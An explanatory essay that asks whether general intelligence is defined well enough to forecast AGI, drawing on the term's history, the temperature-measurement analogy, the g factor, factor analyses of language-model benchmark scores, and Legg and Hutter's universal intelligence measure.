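# Whether general intelligence is defined well enough to say how far away general AI is

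## What the question asks and what a forecast needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an artificial system with general intelligence, meaning the ability to do or learn a wide range of mental tasks. Most people who use the term mean a system at or above human level. Executives at several large technology companies that want to build AGI regularly estimate when it will arrive, but they do not agree on what would count as arrival. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be, or whether "ability" refers to what a system can already do or to how quickly it can learn something new.

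The disagreement usually surfaces when one person says that general AI is about five years away and another replies that the phrase has no meaning, so five years is no better a guess than fifty. Fortune (2025) quoted versions of both views. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in April of that year that AGI would come "within three to five years". That summer Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called AGI "not a super-useful term". More recently, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

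Even Altman, who is trying to build AGI, complains about the term, but sceptics criticise it more strongly. Hanna and Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that it "famously lacks a precise meaning" and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to appear. Glassner (2026) describes in *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)* mentally replacing "AGI" with "bopperousness" whenever it appears outside a technical paper.

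The first speaker has predicted when general AI will arrive, and the second has objected to the term "general intelligence." Whether the objection undermines the prediction depends on what is wrong with the term and how precisely a forecast needs it to be defined.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives the examples of reading zip codes, spotting credit card fraud and filtering spam. The most famous narrow system is probably Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played chess better than almost anyone, but it could not have played draughts unless its engineers had written a new program.

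A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and the same model can then translate a letter, explain a contract, write software and play some chess. That breadth does not make every language model an AGI, because how many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A chess program can improve for decades without coming any closer to AGI, because it gets better only at chess.

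A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks, so it needs the breadth of AGI and a much higher level of ability. In everyday use, people confuse the two terms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. People who use "AGI" in that sense will naturally give a later date for its arrival.

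### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned of an arms race between countries with self-copying molecular factories and very capable AI. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in essentially any part of industrial or military work, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in this work.

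Hardly anyone in AI research noticed, and a group of researchers coined the term again about five years later. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He knew their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not love.

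The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that made everyone else's work "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a strong chess player like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence", liked its echo of the g factor, the single statistical factor that summarises the correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. But he had doubts about all three words. He wrote that "artificial" did not really fit because the aim was not just to build tools, that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

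For some years, only a small community used the term AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" used to dismiss everybody else's research as trivial. Even believers could be hesitant to use it. A profile on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes Hassabis stalling in the opening sentence of a talk in August 2010 before he said "AGI".

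That shyness has gone. Legg and Hassabis went on to found DeepMind, OpenAI put a definition of AGI in its charter, and Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence". In September 2026 Nvidia's head and OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

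### Target, scale and threshold

Any forecast of how far away something is needs a target, a scale for measuring progress towards it, and a threshold on that scale that counts as arriving. On a drive from London to Edinburgh, the target is Edinburgh and the scale is the number of miles left. The threshold might be the city boundary or a friend's front door, and the driver has to pick one because they are some miles apart.

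With all of these in hand, and a speed, the forecast is simple arithmetic:

time left = (threshold − present reading) ÷ speed

A driver with 120 miles to go at 60 miles an hour will arrive in two hours. If two people disagree by six miles about where the finishing line is, their forecasts differ by six minutes for the driver and by two hours for someone walking at three miles an hour. A disagreement about where AGI begins may therefore change a forecast a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how fast AI systems are improving when they reach the disputed range.

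A forecast can have some of these ingredients without the others. Someone hunting for lost keys has a clear target and will know when the search is over, but has no scale, and so cannot say whether the keys are one minute away or an hour. Altman seems to want something closer to a scale with no threshold. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that in January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress to asking whether a system is AGI. Such levels can show progress, but they can't be used to date AGI until someone says which level counts, and Altman remarked that you could find people who would call each of the five AGI.

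A missing threshold can also keep an argument going when people agree on the facts. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

### Ambiguous, vague and incoherent

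"It has no meaning" can express at least three different complaints, and they do very different amounts of damage to a forecast.

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "The bank is five miles away" could refer to a riverbank or a place that lends money, and the listener only needs to know which one the speaker meant, since each is an exact distance away. When a forecast is ambiguous, two people can give different dates without disagreeing about what will happen, or give the same date while expecting different machines. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI is near to people using different definitions without saying so. Toner imagines one speaker who means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, equipped with tools, and another who means an AI that could run civilisation without humans. By the first speaker's definition, AGI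 already exists. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by stating which meaning they are using and making a separate forecast for each.

The word "bald" has a different problem. It has one meaning, but it is vague because nothing settles whether some borderline heads are bald. Suppose everyone agrees that a man with 40,000 hairs is not bald and that a man with 20,000 is. Someone who loses 5,000 hairs a year will spend four years in between, and no fact about his scalp will determine the day he becomes bald. If he loses 20,000 a year, he will spend only one year in between. A vague target therefore gives a range of dates, which may well be narrow enough to be useful.

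Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". The fuzziness did no harm when every system was far from meeting any definition of AGI, but the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. The concept she describes is ambiguous as well as vague, because it covers many related definitions, several of which have unclear boundaries. Forecasters would have to separate the definitions before asking how vague each one is.

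The last fault is incoherence, where nothing could satisfy the phrase. "The largest number" is incoherent because adding one to any number gives a larger one. Someone trying to reach it by counting upwards would pass a thousand and then a million, making steady progress on a well-defined scale, but no predicted date of arrival could be right. Visible progress therefore doesn't prove that a target exists. If AGI is incoherent in this way, no forecast of its arrival can be right, even one with a wider range of dates.

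*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that one-sentence definitions of AGI fail to name a coherent property. On its account, "human-level intelligence" fails because people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to add up abilities. These gaps are real, but they look more like choices nobody has made than like a contradiction. Once someone chooses the people, the tasks and a way to combine the abilities, the phrase has a meaning, though perhaps an arbitrary one. The word "general" is more likely to cause a contradiction. Goertzel concedes that no real system is totally general, so if "general" means "able to do every possible task", AGI can't exist, just as a largest number can't. This problem doesn't arise if the word means "able to do a wide range of tasks".

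### Measuring before defining

People built thermometers and used them for serious work long before anyone could say what temperature was. That is a good reason to doubt the sceptic's inference that, because nobody has defined general intelligence, nobody can say how far away general AI is.

Nobody can observe temperature directly, so a thermometer maker measures something else, such as the height of a liquid in a tube, and infers the temperature from it. That requires a rule linking height to temperature, and the maker cannot test the rule without already knowing the temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, shows what happened when makers used different liquids. All three thermometers in the table have the same marks for freezing and boiling water, with equal divisions between them.

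| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The choice of scale can change a forecast. Suppose a pan of water starts at freezing point, and after ten minutes a mercury thermometer reads 50. An observer who assumes steady progress will expect the pan to boil in another ten minutes. An observer who makes the same assumption but uses the water thermometer will read 26 and expect to wait another 28 minutes. They agree about the target and the threshold, so their forecasts differ only because of the scale.

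Theory was not much help in choosing between the liquids. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculated what temperature each mixture should reach. On his scale, where water boils at 80 degrees, an equal mixture should have come to 40. Mercury showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favored mercury. His calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy both rejected his results. Both wrongly believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, but Dalton's version of the theory implied that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, while Haüy's implied that they were lower.

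Henri Victor Regnault made headway in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they should whatever temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass showed 360.5 and one made with another showed 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340, and Regnault adopted them for high temperatures. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, first proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat engines in 1848, when thermometers had been in use for two centuries. Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". As the NYU notes describe it, people began with the feeling of hot and cold, used it to build crude instruments, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling.

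Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, hold that the same process is at work in all measurement, including tests of smell. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that quality of life is an exception because its meaning, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised. General intelligence could turn out to be like temperature or like quality of life in this respect.

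Temperature had two advantages from early on. Anyone with ice and a fire could reproduce the fixed points, and mercury and alcohol thermometers, despite their differences, ranked any two baths of water in the same order. The closest parallel to this agreement in the study of the mind is the old finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others.

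## General intelligence in psychology: the g factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this finding in 1904, after comparing schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they show no such tendency, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest, surprisingly, was 0.40, between pitch and music.

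Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have found it repeatedly in the century since. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of mental tests. The correlations could have been negative, since students who spend more time on French have less time for mathematics.

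Spearman's explanation was that every mental task draws on a single general ability, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that task. If he was right, g looks like an obvious target for anyone trying to build general intelligence, and mental tests might supply a scale for measuring it.

### How factor analysis extracts g

Factor analysis is a statistical method that starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced them. Spearman's version has one factor:

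test score = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test

Scores and g are in standard units here, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of 1. A test's loading is its correlation with g. Because the tests' specific parts are uncorrelated with each other, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

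Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7, a puzzle test 0.6 and a memory test 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The other five correlations are 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30.

A researcher sees only those six correlations and has to work backwards to the loadings. The loading for vocabulary can be found by multiplying its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, and taking the square root. Here 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. Using memory in place of puzzles gives 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35, which is also 0.64. This agreement is the sign that one factor is enough. With real data the answers agree only roughly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that fit best.

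Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. This is realistic, since g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in a set of tests taken by people.

### Thomson's model without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise even if g did not exist. In his model, the mind has many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* says the model was poorly received at the time because it was hard to understand, but the arithmetic is quite short.

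In a hypothetical model, the mind has 10,000 small processes, and being good at one doesn't predict being good at any other. Each test uses a random sample of them: 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic, 36% for puzzles and 25% for memory. A person's score on a test is the sum of how well the processes it uses are working.

Vocabulary uses 6,400 processes and arithmetic uses 4,900. By chance, 49% of the vocabulary processes will also be arithmetic processes, so the tests have about 3,136 in common. If each process varies equally from person to person, the standard deviation of each test's sum is the square root of the number of processes in it, which is 80 for vocabulary and 70 for arithmetic. The correlation is the number in common divided by the product of the standard deviations, or 3,136 ÷ (80 × 70) = 0.56. It always equals the square root of the product of the shares of all processes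 that the two tests use, here √(0.64 × 0.49).

| Pair of tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: processes in common | Thomson: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.56 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.48 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 0.40 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.42 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic and memory | 0.35 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
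| Puzzles and memory | 0.30 | 900 | 0.30 |

Nobody could tell from these correlations which model had produced them. Factor analysis would extract a factor accounting for 43.5% of the variance in either case, although the people in Thomson's model have no general ability. A person's total over all 10,000 processes correlates with the vocabulary test at 0.8, exactly the test's loading on g, so their g score would estimate that total. Like a decathlete's points, it would summarise performance without causing it.

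The data show that the correlations exist, but not what causes them. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* says the most common view is that g is a cause of people's test scores, while another view is that g is a consequence of them. Tests that each used only one process would help to settle the question, because on Thomson's account two such tests would not correlate. However, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that such tests appear impossible to make.

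### Process overlap and mutualism

Thomson's model is too simple to explain why similar tests, such as two verbal ones, correlate especially strongly, because it assumes that every process is equally likely to be used in any test. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) instead distinguishes executive processes, such as keeping attention on a goal, which are used in nearly every sort of test, from processes used only in verbal tests or only in spatial ones. The executive processes make all tests correlate, and the specialised ones make similar tests correlate more. As in Thomson's model, g summarises the overlap and doesn't correspond to any single ability.

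In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, adapted from mathematical models of ecosystems. In their model, abilities start out more or less separate and then help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary helps a child follow more explanations and so learn to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. *Bridging Brain and Cognition* describes how a positive manifold can emerge in this way from abilities that were only weakly correlated at first. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* explains that the links don't all have to be strong or run in both directions, and that some abilities may affect each other only through a third.

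If mutualism is right, people who score higher on one ability should later gain more in another, which researchers can check by testing the same people twice. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used a sample of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took part twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Those with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A model in which the two abilities help each other fitted these changes better than a model based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also ran a simulation to check that data like theirs could have favoured a rival theory. These studies are good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning help each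 other develop, but they cover only two abilities, and a general ability could exist as well.

### Whether g is a thing

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known objection to g in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a physical thing. Factor analysis will produce a first factor from any table of positive correlations, so in his view, finding one did not show that g was something in the head.

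Defenders of g reply that it predicts too much to be a statistical accident. People with higher g scores tend to do better at school and at work, earn more, and live longer, healthier lives. Different sets of tests also produce nearly the same g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites correlations above 0.95 between the g factors from independently constructed test batteries. Finally, g is heritable, since identical twins resemble each other in it more than fraternal twins do.

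These replies show that a g score carries real information about a person, but they do not show that g is a single cause. A consumer price index, for example, can predict wage demands, but it does not cause the price rises it measures. In Thomson's model, if each of the 10,000 processes were partly heritable, their total would be heritable too, and it would predict success in any job that used enough of them. Gould was right about the limits of what factor analysis can prove, but those limits do not make g scores meaningless.

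### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Spearman's single factor did not fit larger data sets. Cyril Burt showed that some pairs of tests correlated more strongly than g could explain, and Spearman reluctantly accepted that groups of similar tests had factors of their own. In 1938 Louis Thurstone went further and replaced g with seven separate abilities. But those abilities correlated with each other, and *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* recounts how Thurstone eventually accepted g again as a higher-level factor.

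Psychologists today usually use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a hierarchy of abilities with three levels. Narrow abilities, such as knowledge of one subject, are at the bottom. About 16 broad abilities are in the middle, and g is at the top. Ilić and Gignac identify seven of the broad abilities as the most studied.

| Broad ability | Typical task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Completing an unfamiliar pattern of shapes |
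| Comprehension-knowledge | Defining words |
| Short-term memory | Repeating a string of digits |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind |
| Quantitative knowledge | Solving arithmetic problems |
| Processing speed | Telling two briefly shown figures apart |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a passage |

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is named after three psychologists who disagreed about g. John Carroll put g at the top of the hierarchy after surveying decades of studies, but Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory had nothing above the broad abilities.

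The middle level may be more useful than g for defining AGI, because it lists the kinds of task that a "wide range" might include. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built an AGI score on it. But psychologists arrived at the list by studying how people differ, so it can easily miss abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, almost all adults can tell that a cup will fall if they let go of it, so a test of this would produce almost no differences to analyse, although a machine might fail it.

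### Why g gives no distance to AGI

An IQ score, which psychologists often use as an estimate of g, shows how a person compares with a population. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average and higher than about 98% of people's scores. No score corresponds to having no intelligence, so it makes no sense to say that someone with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

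Like the Celsius scale, g has no natural zero. But the Celsius scale has fixed points, whereas a g score depends on who else took the tests. If everyone gained 20 marks on every test, the correlations and everyone's g score would stay the same, even though the whole population had become more able.

Suppose a thousand identical people each get 95 questions out of 100 right on every test. Because their scores don't differ, there are no correlations to calculate and no g factor to extract, even though they are all able.

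Even a strong g factor in mice would not make them nearly as intelligent as people. Some studies of mice have found a general factor that accounts for 55 to 60% of the variance in their performance on cognitive tasks, which is more than in people. Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species on behaviour such as tool use and social learning and found that one factor accounted for 47% of the variance, though that describes differences between species rather than between individuals. The evidence is mixed, however, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues put the average correlation between tasks in non-human animals at only 0.18.

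A machine's score on a human test is also hard to interpret, because g loadings describe how abilities go together in people, and they may go together quite differently in machines. In one Scottish sample, arithmetic had a g loading of 0.68 and vocabulary 0.83, so a person who is quick at arithmetic probably knows a lot of words. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than anyone but has no vocabulary. The psychologist Steven Pinker considers g irrelevant to AI.

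A theory of what makes one mental task harder than another would help forecasters more, because they could then ask about the difficulty of the tasks machines still fail. *Binet's Error* argues that a theory of intelligence should have been about task difficulty from the start, and that the long dispute over how many abilities there are distracted psychologists from it.

One option is to keep the psychological meaning of general intelligence and redefine AGI to match it. Ilić and Gignac point out that people show general intelligence at every level of ability, including low ones. They favour using "AGI" for a pattern of positive correlations across AI systems' test scores, however high or low those scores are. This definition is clear enough to check, but a collection of very weak systems could meet it, and an employer could not use it to predict when a machine could do a person's job.

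### General factors in the scores of AI models

Factor analysis can be applied to any population of test takers, including language models. Each model takes the place of a person, and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, takes the place of a mental test. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, law, history and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.

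Both figures are well above the human ones, and the tests may be part of the reason. They had a median of 300 questions, and longer tests reduce the effect of luck. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four of the broad human abilities below the general factor, but found only one group, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They called their general factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or just what the models had learned.

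Studies from 2026 found much the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models, and Krakauer had complete scores for 19. The most recent study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), covers 96 configurations of leading models as of July 2026. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once.

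| Study | Sample | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 65.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 | 72% (of the variance the tests share) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods. The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop extracting them. Zhu notes that one earlier study of 29 models found three factors, and that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60 models. Still, the first factor is usually much larger than the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis by Burnham in which the second factor was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding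 with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

### Whether scale and training explain the factor

Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A general factor could appear in AI models' test scores for a similar reason. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that mixes large and small models, or old and new ones, will show positive correlations even between unrelated skills.

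Kearns concludes that the main factor is a proxy for model size. The models in his sample ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in the factor. When he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. His conclusion seems too strong, because 0.48 is about the average correlation between tasks among people.

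Kearns's other evidence has a problem too. In his preferred model, the single large factor splits into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. That model accounts for size, but it also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. When Kearns kept the curve and left out size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the change seems to come from the curve.

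Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the true change could be zero. In Krakauer, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77% after a similar adjustment. Both studies still found one factor larger than random data would produce, but not a second.

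So size and date alone probably don't explain the whole factor, but training might explain the rest. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Shared text can't explain why some models score higher than others, but companies differ in how much text they use and how carefully they select it. A better collection could raise scores in law, history and programming together. None of these studies adjusts for the quality of training data. The factor may simply measure how much good training a model has had, with thousands of separate skills improving together, much as in Thomson's model.

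Whatever its cause, the factor is useful for prediction. Zhu used a plain average of eleven benchmarks to predict scores on four others that test professional and computer-based work. The average accounted for 77% of the variance in those scores, compared with 81% when three factors were used instead.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as companies specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models. He acknowledges that the last figure comes from only four models, too few for a test of statistical significance. The factor could also be shrinking because the leading models have all become very good. Once they all score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, which weakens the correlations with other benchmarks.

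Krakauer also converted the factor into a scale from 0 to 100, with 0 for the weakest of the 19 models, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat from 2023, and 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 got 58, and scores rose with release date. Adding a better model to the sample would push o1-preview below 100, even though its abilities would be the same.

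## Intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that, unlike an IQ score, would not depend on who else took the test. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they distilled from other experts' definitions. They then express each part of this definition mathematically.

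### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. On each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward varies from one environment to another. Animal trainers use rewards in the same way. They can't explain a trick to a dog, so they give it a biscuit when it does the right thing.

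In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the only actions are "up" and "down", and the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The available reward halves every round, so the total can never exceed 1. An agent that always alternates earns all of it, one that acts at random earns half on average, and one that keeps choosing "up" earns nothing.

To measure intelligence, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, and simpler ones count for more:

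Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule for producing the next observation and reward |
| E | The set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
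| K(μ) | The complexity of environment μ, in bits |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of environment μ, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | "Add up" |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a trillion random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them has to contain more or less the whole list. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies how it behaves.

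Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then it gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for using Occam's razor, and the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula do the same for machines. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the theorem concerns averages in which every environment has equal weight.

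The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns rewards only at chess, which has a small weight. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it would learn something in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it could be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit what it has seen, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computing power.

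Legg and Hutter's definition does not depend on how an agent works inside, so an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it collected enough reward. They also ignore how much computing power an agent uses, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet's later definition makes efficiency central, but it measures how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how much computing power it uses.

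### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game with a complexity of 3 bits, a maze with 5 and a card game with 8. These numbers are invented, and real games would need much longer programs. Agent A is excellent at the coin game and poor at the other two, while agent B is mediocre at the coin game and excellent at the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
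|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.0625 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 |
| Card game | 8 | 1/256 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 |
| Total | | | | | 0.120 | 0.094 |

Agent A is the more intelligent of the two by this measure, even though B does better in two of the three environments.

Now suppose that, on a different reference machine, the coin game has a complexity of 5 and the maze has a complexity of 3, while the card game stays at 8. A's score is then 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/256, or about 0.054, and B's is 0.5/32 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/256, or about 0.132. B is now more than twice as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

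### The choice of reference machine

Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes can describe a maze in very few bits, while another language might need a long program. With a translator, any of these languages can run programs written in any other, so switching languages changes a complexity by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but Legg and Hutter's formula uses the complexity as an exponent. In the worked example, a change of two bits multiplied or divided a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking. A translator 100 bits long could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

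Hutter later helped show how serious this problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts it as close as anyone likes to the top of the scale. They also proved that AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to the bottom on some reference machines.

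One of their constructions uses an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent whose first action happens to lead to heaven then scores more than 0.999, and every other agent scores less than 0.001, however intelligent it is.

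Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Given any two agents that behave differently, they can construct an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions first differ, and another that does the reverse. An agent that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would rank higher on any reference machine. Since there is no such agent, changing the reference machine may change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, whereas switching between mercury and alcohol thermometers at least didn't change which of two baths measured hotter.

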